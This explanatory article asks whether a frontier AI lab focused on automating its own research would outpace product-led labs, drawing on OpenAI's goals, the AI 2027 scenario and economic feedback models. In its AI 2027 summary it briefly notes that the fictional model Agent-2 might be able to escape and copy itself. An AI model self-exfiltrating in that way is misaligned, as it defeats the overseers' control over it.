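# Aiming frontier AI at automating AI research instead of consumer products

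## The claim and what it compares

Frontier AI laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their day. They sell access to their models, and their researchers use the same models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Some people argue that a laboratory that trained its models mainly for this research, and kept them mostly in-house, would reach superhuman AI sooner than one that tunes chatbots for the public.

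The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a detailed scenario in which a fictional company pulls ahead by training its models to speed up its own research.

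People who run laboratories accept part of this. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". But the same plan has OpenAI giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI with the full range of human mental abilities), so they are hardly proposing to give up on customers. It is fairly common in the industry to think a laboratory should automate research, but the claim that it would go faster by neglecting its products is much stronger and needs its own argument.

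### From chips to a model

A laboratory starts with chips, staff and data. Most of the data goes into pretraining, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a large neural network until it is good at predicting the next bit of text in roughly an internet's worth of writing. Predicting text well takes a great deal of knowledge, which the network acquires during this process. But a pure text predictor makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions like it instead of an answer.

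In post-training, the company trains the network further, first to follow instructions and then to follow them well. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly or respond to well. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems in areas such as code or mathematics, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

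Nobody knows in advance which changes to this recipe will help, so researchers have to try them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, write the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the changes that work to a core training run. A problem at any step can delay all the others.

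The experiments cost far more than the training run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on serving, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. It estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work. These totals are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The totals also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so while the 2024 figures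 give a decent idea of the kinds of spending a laboratory has, they are a poor guide to today's proportions.

Chips can move between uses, at least within research. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, for security reasons. Over the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and OpenAI found that other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity. This example covers only one company in one unusual week, and none of the chips had been serving customers. Still, it fits the debate's underlying assumption that computing power withdrawn from one use will go to another.

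### Two ends of a scale

A research-first laboratory trains its models chiefly to do AI research and uses them mainly inside the company. A product-led laboratory lets its paying or registered users decide, in effect, what its models learn and how it uses its chips. Every real company falls somewhere between these two extremes. A fair comparison requires both laboratories to start with the same chips, staff and money, because otherwise it would compare rich companies with poor ones.

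Real companies can be hard to classify, and OpenAI is an example. Altman and Pachocki divide its history into three phases: pure research, a period as a "product company" that learned from how people used its systems, and a phase now beginning, in which the task is to make advanced AI abundant and useful to everyone. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind its chatbot. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this, saying that long-term research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment".

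Both accounts could be true, since a company can move resources towards a product and still spend most of them on research. More importantly, press reports tend to conflate long-term research with automating research. The research that those employees missed was open-ended work on unfashionable ideas. One of them, Jerry Tworek, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting the old, and people close to him told the newspaper that OpenAI's leadership refused him the chips and staff. A laboratory could deny resources to that kind of work, put everything into language models that write research code for its own staff, and still count as research-first in the sense that matters for speed.

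Coding agents blur the scale further. A coding agent is a model that writes software, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, with little supervision. A bank can pay for one to maintain its payment system, and a researcher at the company that made it can use the same agent to set up an experiment or find out why a training run crashed. OpenAI even states its researchers' use of agents in dollars, at the prices it charges outsiders. Training on programming problems with checkable answers also helps both the bank and the researcher. The Information, a technology news site, reported that one reason OpenAI had concentrated so heavily on coding was to automate research.

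A company that sells mainly to programmers therefore gets a research tool with little extra work. The two ends of the scale differ mainly over skills that are useful for only one of them. A warmer conversational manner may keep chatbot users coming back, but it will do very little for an experiment. Few customers would pay for a model that is good at judging which of forty training methods deserves a month on a giant cluster of chips, but a research-first laboratory would want that more than almost anything. Writing code is also only part of research. It belongs mostly to the building phase in Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which OpenAI uses and which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

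### The argument for speed, and the argument against

The argument for a research-first laboratory is that its gains compound. Researchers can test more ideas because chips that would have served customers run experiments instead. The laboratory can put training effort into research skills rather than into pleasing users. Staff can use a new model as soon as it works, without waiting for the company to prepare a public release and find the chips to serve it. These advantages lead to better methods for building the next model, which is then a better researcher and can help improve the methods again.

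The claim depends mostly on compounding. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to develop each new model, and then it builds an AI that makes its research 20 percent faster than it would be without AI. The next model takes ten months. If every later model gives the same 20 percent speed-up, each one also takes ten months, so the laboratory is faster but isn't accelerating. It accelerates only if later models help more. With speed-ups of 40 and then 60 percent, development takes about eight and a half months and then seven and a half. More chips, better-aimed training and early access can all give a laboratory a head start, but to keep widening its lead, it needs each model to add more to the research than the one before.

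Whether models do this is an open question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable for the same amount of training, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They point out that even full automation of research would not guarantee explosive acceleration, because good ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is relative to the growing difficulty of further progress, how long each development cycle lasts, and how much of an improvement carries over into the next model.

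The same paper notes that progress can be rapid without any self-amplification. Pachocki seems to think something like this happened at OpenAI. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he attributed the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. Rapid progress at a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification unless someone can separate its effect from that of other causes.

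The opposing chain starts with money. A laboratory that turns customers away has less revenue, so it buys fewer chips, and after a few years it may be running fewer experiments than its product-led rival. When OpenAI (2025) described commitments of about $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips, Altman tied the figure to expected revenue growth and to the company's ability to raise capital. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported him saying that OpenAI would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue a year. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a feedback loop in its own right: better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips and data, and these make better models. They consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at the level of single companies. (A state-run project with no customers could escape the problem,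 if the state kept paying.)

A laboratory with few users also learns less from them. Chen argued in his reply to the newspaper that real-world deployment strengthens OpenAI's science by speeding up feedback. Models trained narrowly for research might also be good at little else.

Another objection is that if AI speeds up only some of the steps in research, the remaining steps become bottlenecks. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and says that computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink. Unlike lost revenue, these bottlenecks also affect product-led laboratories. They reduce the reward of the research-first strategy rather than adding to its cost, but if the reward is small enough, the lost revenue outweighs it.

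### Three meanings of "sooner"

People who say that a research-first laboratory would get there sooner can mean at least three things by "there".

They may mean AI that matches the best AI researchers. The argument is strongest here, since this is what the laboratory trains for. Cunningham and colleagues use a related milestone, at which AI can independently make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. The cost condition matters because a system that needs a whole data centre to match a top researcher might hardly change the pace of research, though it would be a remarkable scientific result.

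They may mean AI that exceeds people in all mental work, which is roughly what Good had in mind. Getting there from an AI that excels at AI research takes a further step, which could be short or long. *AI 2027* puts this step within a single year, though its writers thought the process could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. Progress could also stall. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable across the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind, so an AI might become superb at making training more efficient and still be mediocre at law or management, if those fields depend on data that better algorithms cannot replace.

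Or they may mean AI that has large effects on the world, including economic output, medicine, jobs and war. A research-first laboratory has a handicap here because it has chosen not to release its models. It could release them later, but businesses would still have to learn how to use them, and regulators might cause delays. The laboratory could quite easily be the first to build an AI that matches the best AI researchers, yet still be the last to have much effect on anyone outside the company.

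The claim is usually about superhuman ability, but the argument for it is mostly about AI research. Anyone making that argument therefore has to explain why skill at improving algorithms would spread to everything else.

### OpenAI's two dates

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI announced target dates for two internal research goals. By September 2026, it wanted AI research interns that could meaningfully speed up its researchers' work using a lot of computing power. By March 2028, it wanted an automated AI researcher, which Pachocki described as a system that can deliver larger research projects on its own. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman added that the company had missed goals badly before.

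OpenAI gave a fuller definition of "research intern" only in September 2026, in the post where it declared that it had reached the goal. The term means an AI that works under human direction and can complete "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. This standard is modest compared with the three meanings of "sooner", since a person still chooses the problem and judges the result.

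OpenAI has changed the wording of its 2028 goal. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working in tandem with its own staff. By September, OpenAI was again writing of an automated AI researcher by that date, but one that works under human supervision. A system that did half of the company's research alongside its staff would meet the June version but could still fall short of the livestream version, in which the AI was supposed to carry out whole projects by itself. None of the versions requires the AI to match OpenAI's best people. The livestream treated superintelligence as a separate matter. Pachocki thought it possible that systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes" were less than a decade away, but he set no target date for them.

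## How AI 2027 depicts a laboratory built around AI research

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. The team meant it as a forecast. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and put numbers on almost every step, so readers can check the story against events. They later clarified that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought reality would probably be slower than the story.

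### From Agent-0 to Agent-4

OpenBrain starts with an ordinary product, its 2025 public model Agent-0. Companies at the time are advertising AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet, but few people use them. AI 2027 gives no research speed-up for Agent-0.

With Agent-1, OpenBrain shifts its focus to AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to get ahead of both China and its American rivals. The new model is good at many things but great at helping with AI research. In *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland give three reasons for this strength: OpenBrain deliberately prioritises these skills, it can train on its own large codebases, and automatic feedback is easy to provide for coding. A product-led laboratory would also have the last two advantages, so OpenBrain differs mainly in choosing to prioritise these skills.

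By early 2026, OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress 50 percent faster with Agent-1 than it would without AI. This figure does not measure its advantage over rivals, who have AI assistants too. OpenBrain then releases Agent-1 because several competitors have caught up with Agent-0. Late in 2026 it adds Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much. Up to this point, customers eventually get everything the staff have.

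In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 almost continuously, by reinforcement learning on video games, coding problems and research tasks. The company also spends about $4 billion a year paying people to record themselves doing long tasks. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, whereas the latest version of Agent-1 could double it.

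OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2. Its official reason is that the model is dangerous, since the safety team finds that it might be able to escape and copy itself. The company also wants to concentrate on its own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that further training is still improving the model a lot, so the company has little reason to stop and turn it into a product.

Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to discover better training methods, which lead in March 2027 to Agent-3, a model that writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because other parts of the research haven't sped up as much. The company therefore trains Agent-3 in research taste and large-scale teamwork, where it is weak. In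 one kind of exercise, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips and some research problems, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. By June, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as it would be without AI. In July, with rivals approaching, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model small enough to leave most chips free for internal work. It keeps the full Agent-3 for itself, apart from limited access for allied governments, and by August its research is running 25 times as fast as it would without AI.

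Agent-4 follows in September, again for in-house use. A single copy is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human thinking speed. That amounts to the thinking time of 15 million people, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times faster, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test all the ideas. Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2 for China's leading company early in the year, but by August the company is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, also mainly because it lacks computing power.

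### What a 50 percent speed-up is worth

These multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and in its story chips keep arriving at their usual rate even as the models improve. If a normal year's progress is 1, speeding up algorithmic progress by 50 percent raises the algorithmic half from 0.5 to 0.75, while the half from computing power stays at 0.5. The total is 1.25, so AI progress as a whole is only 25 percent faster.

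The two halves, computing power and algorithms, can be added even though better algorithms multiply what the chips can do, because progress here means repeated multiplication. Suppose that in a normal year a laboratory's computing power triples and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. If a year now contains one and a half years' worth of algorithmic progress, efficiency grows by a factor of about 5.2 instead of three, and the combined gain is nearly sixteenfold. At that rate, a ninefold gain takes 9.6 months, which is twelve months divided by 1.25.

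By the same sum, a fourfold speed-up in algorithms gives 2.5 times normal progress overall, and a tenfold one gives 5.5. (The writers round these to about two and five.)

The sum can also give a rough estimate of the effect of losing customers. If OpenBrain gained its 50 percent speed-up by neglecting its products, and the lost revenue halved the growth rate of its computing power, the total would be 0.75 plus 0.25, or 1, the same as before the speed-up. With a tenfold speed-up, the same loss would only reduce the total from 5.5 to 5.25. The actual effect would be larger, because algorithmic research needs chips too. Still, a laboratory takes a much bigger risk if it neglects its customers while its AI is only a modest help than if it does so later.

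A high multiplier also might not last. In an example from AI 2027, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year until AI makes research 100 times faster, after which it halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, the AI hits the same limits within 18 to 37 days.

### How OpenBrain divides its chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimates how a leading AI company would use its computing power. Dean bases the 2024 estimates on OpenAI and the later ones on the scenario.

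| Use of chips | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain gets its first 50 percent research speed-up while dividing its chips among tasks much as OpenAI did in 2024. That gain therefore has to come from what it trains Agent-1 to do and from using the model in-house. The division of chips changes little until 2027, when the AI is already good at research.

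Between 2026 and late 2027, the share of OpenBrain's compute that serves customers falls by 15 percentage points, to 13 percent. The share for training runs falls more, by 20 points. OpenBrain starts no large pretraining runs in 2027 and spends nearly all its training compute on further post-training of a model it already has. The company's total stock of chips grows so fast that customers' 13 percent is still more than 20 times the computing power they had in 2024.

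Running the AI researchers takes only 6 percent of OpenBrain's computing power. Dean keeps this share low because chips for experiments are scarce by then, and more researchers would be of little use without them. The share for experiments grows almost ninefold, and OpenBrain has roughly 500 times as much computing power for them in late 2027 as in 2024.

Dean describes this part of his supplement as "a best guess not an informed forecast", and his starting figures for 2024 are doubtful. He assigns 4 percent of the chips to experiments and 40 percent to training runs, but Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs of released models used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing that year. The two estimates use different categories, and some of what Dean counts as training was probably trial and error. Still, if real laboratories already use far more than 4 percent of their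 chips for experiments, they would gain less from moving chips there than the laboratory in Dean's table does.

### A company with customers

OpenBrain still needs customers. It sells Agent-1, which is a commercial success, and does contract work for the US Department of Defense. The scenario puts its 2026 revenue at $35 billion and its computing costs at $40 billion. Dean puts its revenue at $45 billion that year and $140 billion in 2027, when computing costs reach $100 billion. OpenBrain needs investors just as much. In Dean's account, companies like Microsoft and Amazon build data centres for the AI developers they back because those developers, whose annual revenues are heading into the tens of billions, create enough demand to make it worthwhile.

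So revenue has to triple in the same year that OpenBrain withholds its best models and cuts the customers' share of its chips. On Dean's figures, the number of chips serving customers rises by only about 60 percent between 2026 and 2027, so each of those chips has to bring in nearly twice as much revenue as before. He expects businesses to pay well for AI that can replace a remote worker, and that could be enough.

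OpenBrain's focus on research also depends on its lead. AI 2027 puts the other companies three to nine months behind, so OpenBrain can hold a model back for months and still sell something better than anyone else's. When rivals get close, it releases a cheap, cut-down version of its latest model and regains its lead. If rivals were only a few weeks behind, customers could switch to them while OpenBrain kept its best work to itself. The scenario therefore describes a company that can turn towards research because it is already winning in the market, and it gives little guidance on what would happen to a company that gave up the market first.

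### Objections to the scenario

Critics dispute the inference from good test results to faster research. AI companies compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, so they have a strong incentive to train for them. A score can rise substantially without the model becoming much more useful, and a more useful coding assistant may still do little for research. The forecast behind the scenario assumes that superhuman coders would let researchers try many more variations and would stop hopeless experiments early instead of leaving them to run overnight. Critics reply that ordinary software can already do this, since a single line of code can stop a failed run and a cluster can work through a queue of experiments automatically.

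This reply works for runs that fail obviously, but it works less well when an experiment runs perfectly and someone has to judge whether it is worth finishing. The benefit then comes from research taste rather than coding, and AI 2027 depicts the models as slow to learn research taste.

AI 2027 adjusts test scores before turning them into speed-ups. Its main evidence is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The writers extrapolated this trend, then added an allowance for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. They also heavily discounted the value of coding, which is why a huge workforce of superhuman coders yields only a fourfold speed-up. Both adjustments are guesses, and a sceptic can reasonably make them larger.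 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, and the company Mechanize. People can expect the same benchmark scores but interpret them differently, and so disagree by years about when human-level AI will arrive.

Critics also complain that the story suits investors, particularly OpenAI's. OpenBrain closely resembles OpenAI, having more chips is nearly always decisive, and in one of the two endings OpenBrain absorbs its American rivals' computing power with the government's help. The writers deny any wish to hype AI and say they hope that what they depict won't happen. Kokotajlo also left OpenAI over safety concerns. Critics answer that someone can leave a company over safety and still share its assumptions about technology, such as its faith in computing power. Against that faith,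 they cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became prominent with relatively few chips, and Llama 4, which disappointed even though Meta had plenty. The critics have a fair point about where the assumptions come from, but a forecast that suits investors can still be right, so what has happened since is a better test.

### The record so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario. They found that progress on their quantitative predictions was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, but nearly half of those concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

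In the scenario's first year, OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than AI 2027 predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. But AI sped up AI research less than predicted, because it helped a good deal with coding but not as much with the rest of the research.

Part of the shortfall in research comes from an overestimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By the project's revised estimate, AI was helping research at the end of 2025 about as much as the project had originally thought it was at the start of the year.

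The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85. But METR's time horizons were growing almost exactly as fast as in a central run of the writers' forecasting model. This gives the critics some support, because the forecast's main measure was on schedule while the research gains it was supposed to predict were not. The mistaken starting point makes it hard to know how much this supports them.

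The AI Futures Project also found the race much closer than predicted, with the top American companies zero to two months apart. With such a small lead, a company that copies OpenBrain by withholding its best model may soon be selling a worse model than its competitors.

The writers have since become more confident that progress will be fast. They now track a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

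By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. If nobody deliberately slows progress, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of that pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent. They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but its section on mid-2026 less so, because China apparently hadn't merged its AI projects. They also corrected their forecasting model, which had ignored the time needed to retrain an AI with new algorithms. The correction makes a very fast final stage, like OpenBrain's in late 2027, less likely.

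The same update includes a simpler forecast of the automated coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that they worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. Based on a later METR study, Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 4 percent as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from there, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

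## How better AI researchers speed up the next model

AI 2027 projects, based on judgment, that each new model will speed up research more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions under which this would happen by applying a standard economic model of innovation to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a laboratory needs less training compute to reach a given capability. Efficiency has already risen a great deal. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

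### The feedback condition

A laboratory's past discoveries affect how quickly it makes new ones, even without help from AI. They can make research easier, because new methods build on old ones, or harder, because researchers have already found the simplest improvements. Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Here the input is the efficiency the laboratory has already reached, and the output is the efficiency it adds per year.

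The growth rate of a laboratory's efficiency depends on how much its yearly gains rise with the efficiency it already has. If doubling efficiency doubles the yearly gain, an elasticity of one, the percentage growth rate stays the same. If the elasticity is below one, growth slows unless the laboratory keeps adding staff or chips. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below one, so steady growth there takes more and more research.

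AI adds a second effect, the loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities, one for each step. Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs, requires that:

effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

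Suppose, using invented numbers, that the effect of past discoveries is 0.5, that a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes a model 2 percent more capable, and that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 percent. The loop contributes 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, for a total of 0.9. The AI helps, but growth still slows unless the laboratory adds staff or chips. If the 0.2 rises to 0.3, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates even without more staff or chips.

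The number of chips does not appear in this condition. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which has a closely related threshold, extra computing power makes progress faster without changing whether it amplifies itself. A laboratory that moves its customers' chips to research could therefore gain speed and still be on the wrong side of the threshold. (The chips would matter more if a shortage of them were what kept the AI from being useful.)

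Even above the threshold where feedback offsets the growing difficulty of research, an improvement doesn't lead to better research until the laboratory has built it into a working successor. Suppose the feedback is 1.5 times as strong as the threshold requires, and each improvement takes six months to start improving research. By the formula in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a small gain then doubles no faster than about every ten months, however much research the laboratory does in between.

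The loop can also span several laboratories, which can accelerate together by learning from each other even if none could do so alone. In one scenario in the same paper, three laboratories that share improvements freely go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three closed laboratories take 6.1 years despite doing more research of their own. These figures follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured how strongly real laboratories help each other. Still, secrecy may have a drawback for a research-first laboratory. If it keeps its methods to itself, it can learn from its rivals but can't benefit from what they would have done with its discoveries.

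### What one point of capability has to add

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines many benchmarks. Comparing models' scores with their training compute, they estimate that one percent more compute adds about 0.065 points, which gives an elasticity of 6.5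 on their scale. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

The remaining, middle number is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, progress accelerates by itself if each point adds more than about 15 percent. This threshold is the extra research effort needed to gain the next point, because a point takes about 15 percent more efficiency and, with a return of 1, efficiency grows in proportion to effort.

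Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured the effect of a single point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate an average over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9 percent per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

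Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain is also in the engineers' own work, which is only one of the inputs to research. The figure comes from a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16 points.

All of this makes 9 percent look too high, but it is an average, and the recent effect could be larger. If the first eight points raised productivity by a third and the next eight tripled it, the total would still be fourfold, but each recent point would have added nearly 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

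The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of building a model. A tenfold gain would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the observed 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 22 percent.

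Older studies of the trade-off between training and running a model offer another way to estimate the middle number. They imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. How much those copies add to research depends on how big a part of it they do, which the share of the budget spent on them roughly shows if the company spends its money well. At the top of the range, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach 15 percent per point. At the bottom, even the entire budget would fall just short. No laboratory publishes this share, but in Dean's forecast OpenBrain uses only 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers, which would suggest an effect of at most about 2 percent per point. However, the studies are out of date, and a laboratory that could get much more out of its AI researchers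 would presumably run more of them.

So the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but the uncertainty in any one of these inputs is large enough to reverse that conclusion.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The calculation treats capability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues also split it into narrow and broad capabilities, and only narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, enter the feedback condition. If a model gets better at drafting contracts, that helps the feedback loop only through the money the model earns.

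If a laboratory can choose which skills its training improves, any effort it puts into broad skills could instead have strengthened the loop in which each model speeds up research on the next. This is the strongest theoretical reason to aim at research directly.

But the condition depends on how much research skill improves with each generation, and a high level of skill isn't enough to meet it. If a laboratory retargeted its training so that every current and future model was 30 percent more useful for research than it would otherwise have been, research would speed up and the laboratory would get ahead of its rivals. But each new model would add the same percentage to research effort as before, so a loop that was fizzling out would still fizzle out. Retargeting changes this only if it makes research skill grow faster from one model to the next, or if AI becomes much more useful above a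 certain level of skill. In the second case, a laboratory that reached that level early would start accelerating early. The recent rise in the usefulness of AI for research makes this plausible, though it doesn't show how much of the rise came from targeting research.

A laboratory's algorithms could improve faster and faster without any acceleration in the general usefulness of its models. Broad capabilities will accelerate only if they keep responding to better algorithms, and a shortage of data in some fields could weaken that response. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come first, partly because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

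The two kinds overlap, as they do in coding, and narrow progress could also lead to broader gains. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use, and either would help with almost everything. A research-first laboratory that wants general superhuman ability is betting on a discovery of this kind.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

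An AI that has a hundred good ideas a day still needs chips to test them. Better researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips by choosing their experiments carefully and learning more from small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far this goes by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labour. If the elasticity is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below one, the scarce input eventually limits progress, and at zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

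In 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. By this measure, computing and researchers are good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

But the best models also grew much larger, so an experiment at close to full scale took more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

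For a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, it matters a great deal which of these two versions is right. With an elasticity of 2.58, AI researchers could keep speeding up progress as long as new ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly. With an elasticity near zero, they could do so only if ideas became so much easier to find as algorithms improved that a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

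The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although its effect is one of the things they are trying to measure. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. The first version isn't robust either, because its elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below one, when compute is priced differently.

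### Discoveries that need scale

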